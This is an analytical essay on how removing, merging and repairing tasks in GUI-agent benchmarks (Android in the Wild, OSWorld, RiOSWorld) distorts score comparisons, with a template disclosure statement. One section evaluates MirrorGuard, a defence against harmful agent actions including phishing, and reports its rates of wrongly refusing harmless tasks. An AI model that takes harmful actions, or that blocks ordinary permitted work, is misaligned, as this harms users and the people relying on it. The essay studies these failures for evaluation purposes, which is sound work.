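The re-run in *Digi-Q* allows a very rough estimate of Hi-Agent's lead over DigiRL. DigiRL passed 55 of the 96 shopping tasks in that run. If Newegg and Costco had already stopped working, all 55 passes came from the 66 to 74 tasks on the other shops, a success rate of 74% to 83%. If DigiRL did equally well on eBay, Hi-Agent's lead would be between 8 and 17 percentage points.

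The third step would give a better answer without any new runs. With per-task results for Hi-Agent and the re-run of DigiRL, a reader could leave out Newegg and Costco and compare the agents on Best Buy, Target and Walmart. The dates would still differ, but the two shops known to cause problems would no longer affect the result.

Wu and colleagues kept 68.8% as their main result and put the higher score in a separate table. This lets readers see the effect of the replacement, and it is much better than reporting 91.2% under the original name without disclosing the change.

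### How MobileGUI-RL curated its tasks

Shi and colleagues started from DigiRL's evaluation scripts and edited the general and shopping tasks. They reviewed the general tasks by hand and removed those that their emulator could not run reliably, mainly tasks such as installing particular third-party apps, which left 300 general tasks. They found many duplicates among the shopping tasks and merged similar ones until 150 were left.

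The appendix gives a reasonable purpose for both edits, but the paper reports only the final task counts. It omits the original number of tasks, the rule for judging two tasks similar, and a list of the tasks kept. It also cites a different dataset, Android in the Zoo, as the source of the tasks. This may be only a citation error, but it makes their origin less certain.

The 300 general tasks can't all come from DigiRL's test set, which has only 96, and neither can the 150 shopping tasks. Some could come from DigiRL's training sets, which contain 545 general and 438 shopping tasks, or from parts of Android in the Wild that DigiRL never used.

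Removing app installations probably had a modest effect on the general score. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* prints a list of 40 general tasks, two of which are installations ("Install the Twitter app" and "Install the Google app"). If installations make up about 5% of the general tasks and an agent would fail them all, removing them raises a score of 62.0% to 65.3%. But a sample of 40 is too small to give a precise share, and Shi and colleagues also removed other tasks.

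The bounds are almost useless without the original number of tasks. MobileGUI-7B, the smaller of the two agents, passed 196 of the 300 general tasks. Its score on the full set would be between 63.2% and 66.5% if that set had 310 tasks, but between 36.0% and 80.9% if it had 545.

The effect of the merging is even harder to judge. DigiRL's shopping tasks come in three levels of difficulty:

- go to costco.com;
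- go to costco.com and search for a pair of Bose headphones;
- go to costco.com, search for the headphones and select the first result.

A reviewer could easily call these near-duplicates, since each repeats the previous one and adds a step. Merging them would make the test set harder if only the third were kept, or trivial if only the first were. Without the merging rule, readers can't tell whether Shi and colleagues merged tasks like these or only combined different products.

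*MobileGUI-RL* doesn't mention removing any shopping tasks that failed to run, either. Newegg and Costco caused problems for other groups both before and after the paper came out in July 2025. If tasks on those shops stayed in the set, they would lower every agent's score.

### Comparisons within MobileGUI-RL

Comparisons between the agents in the paper avoid most of these problems because all the agents attempted the same curated tasks. Every percentage for the general and shopping tasks equals a whole number of passes out of 300 or 150, which is consistent with the stated totals.

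| Agent | General, out of 300 | Shopping, out of 150 | AndroidWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 147 (49.0%) | 30 (20.0%) | 22.0% |
| MobileGUI-7B | 196 (65.3%) | 34 (22.7%) | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 128 (42.7%) | 37 (24.7%) | 31.5% |
| MobileGUI-32B | 174 (58.0%) | 46 (30.7%) | 44.8% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 144 (48.0%) | 25 (16.7%) | 33.0% |

Shi and colleagues trained each of the two MobileGUI agents from the Qwen model of the same size. On the general tasks, training added 49 passes for the 7B model, well beyond the margin of error for 300 tasks, and 46 for the 32B model.

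The training clearly helped on the general tasks, but the shopping tasks provide little evidence either way. The 7B model gained only four passes out of 150 on the shopping tasks. Even if it kept all 30 of the original model's passes, the two models would differ on only four tasks, and two equally good agents would split four such tasks 4 to 0 in one model's favor about one time in eight. The 32B model gained nine passes, which is more encouraging but could still be luck.

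Curation could still have affected the size of these gains. If both agents would have failed the removed general tasks, leaving them out widened the gap slightly but could not have created it.

### Why MobileGUI-7B and DigiRL have no common score

DigiRL's 67.2% and MobileGUI-7B's 65.3% can't be compared directly, although both appear under the name Android in the Wild, because the first is a shopping score and the second is a general score. DigiRL's general score was 71.9%, and MobileGUI-7B's shopping score was 22.7%.

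Matching the categories doesn't solve the problem, because each of the first five steps leads to a dead end:

- The task lists differ, and nobody outside the group can tell how much they overlap.
- The tests took place at least several months apart, on live websites that had started blocking agents. Shi and colleagues mention limits of both 25 and 15 steps for training but none for the final tests, and they don't name the model that judged those tests.
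- Neither paper includes a result for each task.
- DigiRL isn't among the agents that Shi and colleagues tested on their curated tasks.
- Bounds require a known overlap. If all 96 of DigiRL's shopping tasks were among the 150, MobileGUI-7B could have passed at most 34 of them, or 35.4%. If none were, its score on them could be anything from 0% to 100%.

That leaves the sixth step, stating that the published results don't show which agent is better. Blocked websites, harder tasks left after merging, or a stricter judge could each account for part of the 44.5-point gap between the shopping scores. Still, the gap is large, and DigiRL may well be better at the simple shopping tasks it trained on.

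Bai and colleagues, however, counted some impossible tasks as failures, such as opening the Amazon app when the emulator didn't have it. Shi and colleagues removed general tasks of that kind, which should make their general scores higher by comparison.

Running DigiRL on the 300 and 150 curated tasks would settle most of this. The researchers would have to reproduce the home screen DigiRL trained on, or its score might mainly reflect where the icons are.

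### The AndroidWorld score

The AndroidWorld scores in the same table are much easier to compare with those in other papers. Shi and colleagues used the benchmark's official evaluation code and procedures and don't report removing or merging any of its tasks. AndroidWorld is also self-contained and checks results with scripts, so its scores don't depend on live websites or an AI judge.

Wu and colleagues also tested Hi-Agent on AndroidWorld. With two 3B models, the size they used for Android in the Wild, it scored 26.3%, nearly four points behind MobileGUI-7B's 30.0%. On the general tasks of Android in the Wild, Hi-Agent appears to lead MobileGUI-7B by more than 22 points, 87.9% to 65.3%. Part of that reversal may be real, because Hi-Agent's training for the general tasks used instructions from Android in the Wild. But the AndroidWorld scores come from the same 116 templates, while the Android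 in the Wild scores come from 96 tasks in one paper and 300 in the other.

AndroidWorld scores still need the second step, because two groups may have used different random seeds. MobileGUI-7B's 30.0% doesn't match any whole number of passes out of 116, which suggests an average over several runs or a rounded figure. Training can also differ. Wu and colleagues trained Hi-Agent on all 116 templates, with different random values from those in the test, and count this as no overlap between training and test. MobileGUI-7B was trained on other generated tasks, so Hi-Agent had more practice with the kinds of task in the test.

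Ag

ents' names also need checking. Wu and colleagues list UI-TARS at 46.6% on AndroidWorld, while Shi and colleagues list UI-TARS-7B at 33.0%. The higher score probably belongs to a larger UI-TARS model. A reader who overlooked the "7B" could attribute the gap to different test setups instead of different models.

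## Disclosing what was removed or merged

Much of the guesswork in comparing curated scores comes from unpublished files that the researchers must have had when they ran their tests. MobileGUI-RL's appendix gives final task counts but no task list, and some WebVoyager developers removed tasks without identifying them. A group that keeps records while it edits a benchmark can publish them in an afternoon. A reader who tries to reconstruct the edits a year later may find that the websites have changed and the emulator is no longer available.

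### What a reader needs

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the tasks and checkers | Start from the same files as the researchers |
| Task counts before and after, by category | See which skills gained or lost weight |
| Identifiers of the kept tasks | Run another agent on the same set, or find its overlap with a different set |
| A reason for each removal | Challenge the removal, or restore the task once the obstacle has gone |
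| A map from each merged task to the one that represents it | Undo the merge, or apply it to older results |
| Who decided, and whether they had seen any agent's results | Judge whether the choice of tasks could favour the group's own agent |
| Each agent's result on each task | Recalculate scores on any shared subset and compare agents task by task |
| Older agents' scores on the curated set | Compare agents on the same tasks |
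| The full-set score with removed tasks counted as failures | Make a cautious comparison with published full-set scores |

A benchmark's name is rarely enough to identify the version. A commit hash is better because it refers to one exact state of a set of files. Sandboxes have the same problem, since researchers often identify a virtual machine or container by a label such as "latest", which can point to different software a month later.

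Researchers should first record the reason for each removal, the merging decisions, and what the reviewers knew when they made these decisions, because readers can't work these out from the other items. With the version, the identifiers and the per-task results, readers can count the tasks in each category and calculate a full-set lower bound themselves. A single spreadsheet could hold nearly everything, with one row for every task in the full set, including the removed ones. XLANG Lab's public log of OSWorld fixes is a similar record for repairs.

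The last item in the table needs some care if the group also repaired tasks. Suppose a group takes a benchmark of 100 tasks, keeps 80 unchanged, repairs 10 and removes 10. Its agent passes 60 of the unchanged tasks and 8 of the repaired ones, for a curated score of 75.6%. The lower bound on the original benchmark is 60%, not 68%, because the agent might have failed those 8 repaired tasks in their original form. Merged variants that nobody ran also count as failures in this calculation.

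### How ENVS cut 368 tasks to 300

*ENVS* (June 2026) is a good example of disclosure, with a few gaps. It started with 368 OSWorld tasks and applied two filters, one after the other.

The first filter removed 13 tasks that did not work reliably with a "soft reset", which returns the virtual machine to a saved snapshot instead of rebuilding it. This left 355 tasks. The checkers for the 13 tasks gave inconsistent results, usually because the task depended on files that the snapshot didn't restore. It would be wrong to call these tasks unexecutable, because a full rebuild might have kept them in the test, though runs would have been slower.

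The second filter removed 55 tasks that needed web addresses the sandbox couldn't reach without an authenticated proxy, which left 300.

| Application | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chrome | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| Several applications together | 101 | 72 | 29 |
| Operating system | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| VS Code | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 47 | 46 | 1 |
| Thunderbird | 15 | 14 | 1 |
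| LibreOffice Calc | 47 | 47 | 0 |
| GIMP | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| VLC | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 368 | 300 | 68 |

Chrome lost almost two-thirds of its tasks, and its share of the score fell from 12.5% to 5.3%. The three LibreOffice programs lost only one task between them, so their combined share rose from 31.8% to 38.7%. An agent that is good at office documents and poor at browsing would score higher after the change. These counts are much more informative than the true statement that the pool "preserves all 10 OSWorld application categories".

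The supplementary files include the list of 355 tasks and the list of 300, which together concisely record why each of the 68 tasks was removed. A task missing from the first list failed the reset test, and a task that appears only in the first list failed the network test. A reader with the original list could also count how many of OSWorld's intentionally impossible tasks remain, which the table doesn't show.

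However, the lists don't give each task's obstacle. A reader can't tell which of the 55 tasks needed an account and which were blocked by region, although the first group may be much easier to restore. The description of the filters also omits how many resets each task had to survive and who judged whether a page was reachable. It gives the source of the tasks as "the public OSWorld test suite", which could mean the original tasks or the repaired ones. Task identifiers may not show which version was used, because XLANG Lab repaired tasks in place.

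### Training on part of the test set

The agents in *ENVS* also trained on 86 of the 300 test tasks. *ENVS* discloses this prominently and reports results for those 86 tasks separately from the other 214. Each agent had eight attempts at each task and received credit if any attempt succeeded.

| Agent | 86 training tasks | 214 other tasks | All 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% |
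| Trained with ARPO, an earlier method | 81.4% | 4.7% | 26.7% |
| Trained with ENVS | 87.2% | 7.5% | 30.3% |

The agent completed 91 tasks, for an overall score of 30.3%, but it had trained on 75 of them. If the results for those tasks weren't reported separately, a reader might think the agent could complete about 30% of unfamiliar desktop tasks.

The 7.5% isn't a fair estimate of that ability either. The training tasks were ones the original model occasionally completed, so the unseen tasks were those it almost never completed. A random split would probably have produced a higher score on the unseen tasks. The researchers report how they chose the 86 tasks, so readers can see that the low score is partly due to the selection.

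The separate columns also help readers compare methods. ENVS passed 11 more tasks than ARPO overall, with five of them from the training group and six from the 214 unseen tasks, where it passed 16 to ARPO's 10. A reader can't calculate the paired margin for that six-task lead without a file of per-task results.

Counting the 68 removed tasks as failures gives 24.7% for ENVS, 21.7% for ARPO and 18.5% for the original model. If the ENVS agent had passed all 68, it would have scored 43.2%. The range from 24.7% to 43.2% is too wide to be much use for comparing ENVS with a published score on the full set, but it doesn't affect the comparisons within the paper.

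### Removing whole categories from a safety test

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, removed two of the 13 risk categories in RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark, instead of removing individual tasks. In January 2026 they used the remaining 11 to test MirrorGuard, a defence that rewrites a GUI agent's reasoning when it seems to be heading towards a harmful action.

They dropped the phishing email category because its tasks use a live Gmail account. If an agent permanently deletes a message, nobody can restore the account to its starting state for the next run. This is a sound reason not to use the tasks as they stand. A mail server that researchers control would solve the problem, much like the copied web services in OSWorld 2.0, but it would take more work.

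The reason for dropping phishing websites is more debatable. These tasks use visually identical copies of real sites, so only the web address reveals the danger. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents often start on the fake page, and that penalising them for using it would not measure realistic phishing detection. The point about the starting page is fair, but the researchers could have repaired the tasks by starting the agent on a search page or an email with a link. Real phishing sites often look genuine too, and checking the address is a standard way to catch them. MirrorGuard's training includes checking web addresses before acting, so the category might have been a useful test of it.

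In the remaining 11 categories, MirrorGuard reduced the share of unsafe results for the agent UI-TARS from 66.5% to 13.0%. If all 13 categories had the same number of tasks, the full-benchmark rate with MirrorGuard could be anywhere from 11.0%, if it handled every phishing task safely, to 26.4%, if it handled none safely. Without MirrorGuard, the rate would be between 56.3% and 71.7%. The defence helps a great deal even in the worst case, but the full-benchmark rate with it could be about twice the reported 13.0%.

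An average is also a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who can choose the method that works best. An agent that is safe in 11 categories but helpless against phishing is still an easy target. When researchers remove a category of attack from a safety test, they should report the omission next to the score and avoid general claims about protection against that threat.

Zhang and colleagues name the two categories they dropped and explain why, so anyone with RiOSWorld's task list can delete the same tasks. The results table gives percentages but no task counts, which means a reader would also need that list to calculate bounds without assuming the categories are equal in size.

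### The 39 ordinary tasks in MirrorGuard

A defence can look safe by refusing everything, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how often it wrongly blocked harmless tasks. They used "test_small", a published OSWorld subset of 39 tasks. Naming the subset lets other groups find the tasks if the file hasn't changed. They measured refusals instead of completed tasks because some agents completed so few that a defence's effect would be hard to see.

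Across six agents, MirrorGuard wrongly refused 5.1% of the tasks on average, compared with 8.1% for a defence that uses a larger model with instructions but no special training. With 39 tasks per agent, that is 12 wrong refusals against 19. MirrorGuard's advantage comes entirely from one agent, based on GPT-4.1, on which the untrained defence made 11 of its 19 wrong refusals. On the other five agents, the untrained defence wrongly refused fewer tasks than MirrorGuard, eight against 11.

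The small test set also leaves the refusal rate for any one agent uncertain. MirrorGuard refused two of UI-TARS's 39 tasks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 17%. A subset of this size is enough to establish that a defence doesn't block most ordinary work, but too small to distinguish a 3% refusal rate from a 10% one.

### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers

The best-known list of standards in this area is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025). Of its 43 items, ten cover whether the tasks are valid, 20 cover whether the checkers are valid, and 13 cover reporting.

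The ten items on task validity cover much of what a group should test before removing anything. Three are about tools. Benchmark developers should specify software versions, make sure outside services are available, and detect interruptions. Three more are about the sandbox, which should start clean, keep the answers away from the agent, and stay fixed after release. The last four are to verify the correct answers, verify that each task can be solved, provide a program that solves the tasks automatically, and investigate strange results in trial runs, such as agents failing easy tasks.

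The first reporting items are publishing the data and the testing software. Others cover protection against leaked tasks, plans for updates, and a clear statement of what the benchmark measures. Developers should also describe how they looked for flaws, estimate the effect of any that remain, and report statistical uncertainty. The last two items are results for a non-AI baseline, such as human experts, and for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

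In the checklist's own assessment, OSWorld met eight of the ten task-validity items and WebArena met four. Each met six of the 13 reporting items. OSWorld received credit for verifying that its tasks could be solved, because people had checked them before release. Yet the same assessment found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. A yes-or-no item about past verification can't show which tasks have broken since, so a dated list of the tasks that still work would be more useful.

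The checklist omits most of what a reader needs to understand curation. It has no item for task counts before and after, identifiers of the kept tasks, a record of which tasks were merged, whether reviewers knew the results, per-task outcomes, re-runs of older agents on the edited set, or a score on the full set. The item on describing steps taken to "prevent, identify, and correct flaws" comes closest to requiring reasons, but a group could satisfy it by writing, "We removed broken tasks."

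This gap is understandable, since most items are written for people who build benchmarks, and those who remove tasks are often running someone else's benchmark. The checklist is still practical for its main purpose. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research, covers the checklist's three parts in two paragraphs and names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap. A similar paragraph about curation would add little to a paper's length.

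### Reporting proposals from 2026

Some newer proposals are for the people who run the tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose scores differed by about ten points for what seemed to be the same model on the same benchmark. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's files, they still couldn't tell which report to cite.

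One study scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on how fully each identified the test, the agent's software, the model settings, the cost and the causes of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on older question-and-answer or programming tests averaged 0.66. WebArena scored 0.50 and OSWorld 0.30. These averages are weak evidence of how well groups disclose curation today, because one person did all the scoring and the papers introduced benchmarks instead of reporting later results on them.

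One problem they describe is "silent subsetting", in which a group runs part of a benchmark and reports the score as if it had run all of it. They propose generating a small file with every run to record the benchmark's version and commit, the subset's name, the number of tasks and the checker's version. Such a file would have answered many of the questions about published OSWorld scores. But under their rules, a task count is enough to disclose a subset, so a group could report "300 tasks" and get full credit without identifying the tasks or explaining what happened to the rest.

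*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a stricter package that includes the exact commit for both the environment and the task set, along with full logs of each run. Dong and colleagues recommend giving tasks, environments and checkers a joint version number, and publishing screenshots and timestamps so that readers can check whether a task that a group called impossible really was.

Ndzomga calls for a simpler record, a plain file with one row for each combination of agent and task, giving the result, the model, the software around it and the date. Benchmark operators already produce this information when they calculate a score, but most don't publish it, and others scatter it across many logs. *Emergence WebVoyager* suggests formally removing any task that becomes impossible and then updating every earlier score. The file would make this workable, because operators could quickly recalculate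 the scores from the per-task results. Nobody can do so without knowing whether each older agent had passed the removed task.

Researchers can also shrink the denominator after a run by excluding attempts that crashed. *ETA* (2026), which tests agents on robot-style tasks, recommends recording why each attempt ended and labeling task failures separately from faults in the testing system. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, states in advance that failures of the judging service don't count, but that an agent fails if it invents a tool or gets stuck until time runs out. It also reports that all 16 runs received valid grades on all 555 tasks, so readers know that nothing was excluded.

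Neither the Agentic Benchmark Checklist nor Moghadasi and Ghaderi's file includes a map of merged tasks, and neither records whether the reviewers had seen results. Groups that merge or remove tasks will have to add both themselves.

### The costs of disclosure

Publishing test material can make a benchmark easier to cheat. Developers may train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and an agent with internet access may find the answers during the test. The risk depends on what a group publishes. Identifiers of tasks that are already public reveal almost nothing new, but complete recordings of successful runs reveal much more, as D'Oro and colleagues' replay script showed.

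A sensible compromise is to publish the identifiers, reasons and results, and to share solutions and recordings only with researchers who ask for them. For a private test set, a group can publish a checksum of the task list so that anyone can confirm that a list released later is the same one. Dong and colleagues also suggest blocking outside websites when a benchmark runs on its own copies of websites. This prevents an agent from looking up answers during the test, but it doesn't prevent models from being trained on them.

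Re-running older agents is the most expensive item. The *ENVS* protocol requires 2,400 runs for each agent on each version of the test, at eight attempts per task. Budgeting is also difficult because none of the eight agent papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined reported what its runs cost.

Groups can avoid much of this expense when per-task results have been published. If a group removes 20 tasks from a self-contained benchmark and repairs 15, it can recalculate an older agent's score on the unchanged tasks and run the agent only on the 15 repaired ones. It should also repeat a few unchanged tasks to check that its setup gives similar results. If no per-task results exist, the group could re-run only the closest competitor, or test it on 100 randomly chosen curated tasks. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ±10 points, which is enough to confirm a 20-point lead but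 not a five-point one.

Documenting removed tasks takes little time. At five minutes per task, recording a specific reason for each of the 68 tasks removed in *ENVS* would take less than six hours. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the papers they examined, and they conclude that automatic logging would help more than stricter reviewers. To save the settings at the end of each run, they wrote additions of about 30 lines for two existing agent programs.

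Counting removed tasks as failures can also hurt the group's reputation, because it can lower the score but never raise it, and a careless reader may quote the lower figure as the agent's real result. Reporting both scores with their task counts reduces that risk.

### A model disclosure

The following example statement is for an invented benchmark called DeskTrail. The details go in an attached file, so the statement can fit in a paper's main text.

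> We tested on DeskTrail 2.1 (commit 4f9c2e) in October 2026. From its 200 tasks, we removed ten browser tasks that need logins and two system tasks that need Bluetooth. We merged 12 near-duplicate office tasks into four, keeping one from each group at random. This left 180 tasks: 50 browser (was 60), 82 office (was 90) and 48 system (was 50). Two reviewers decided on these changes before seeing any results. Our agent passed 126 tasks (70.0%), and the re-run baseline passed 108 (60.0%). Counting all 20 missing tasks as failures gives 63.0% and 54.0%. The attached file lists identifiers, reasons, merges and per-task results.
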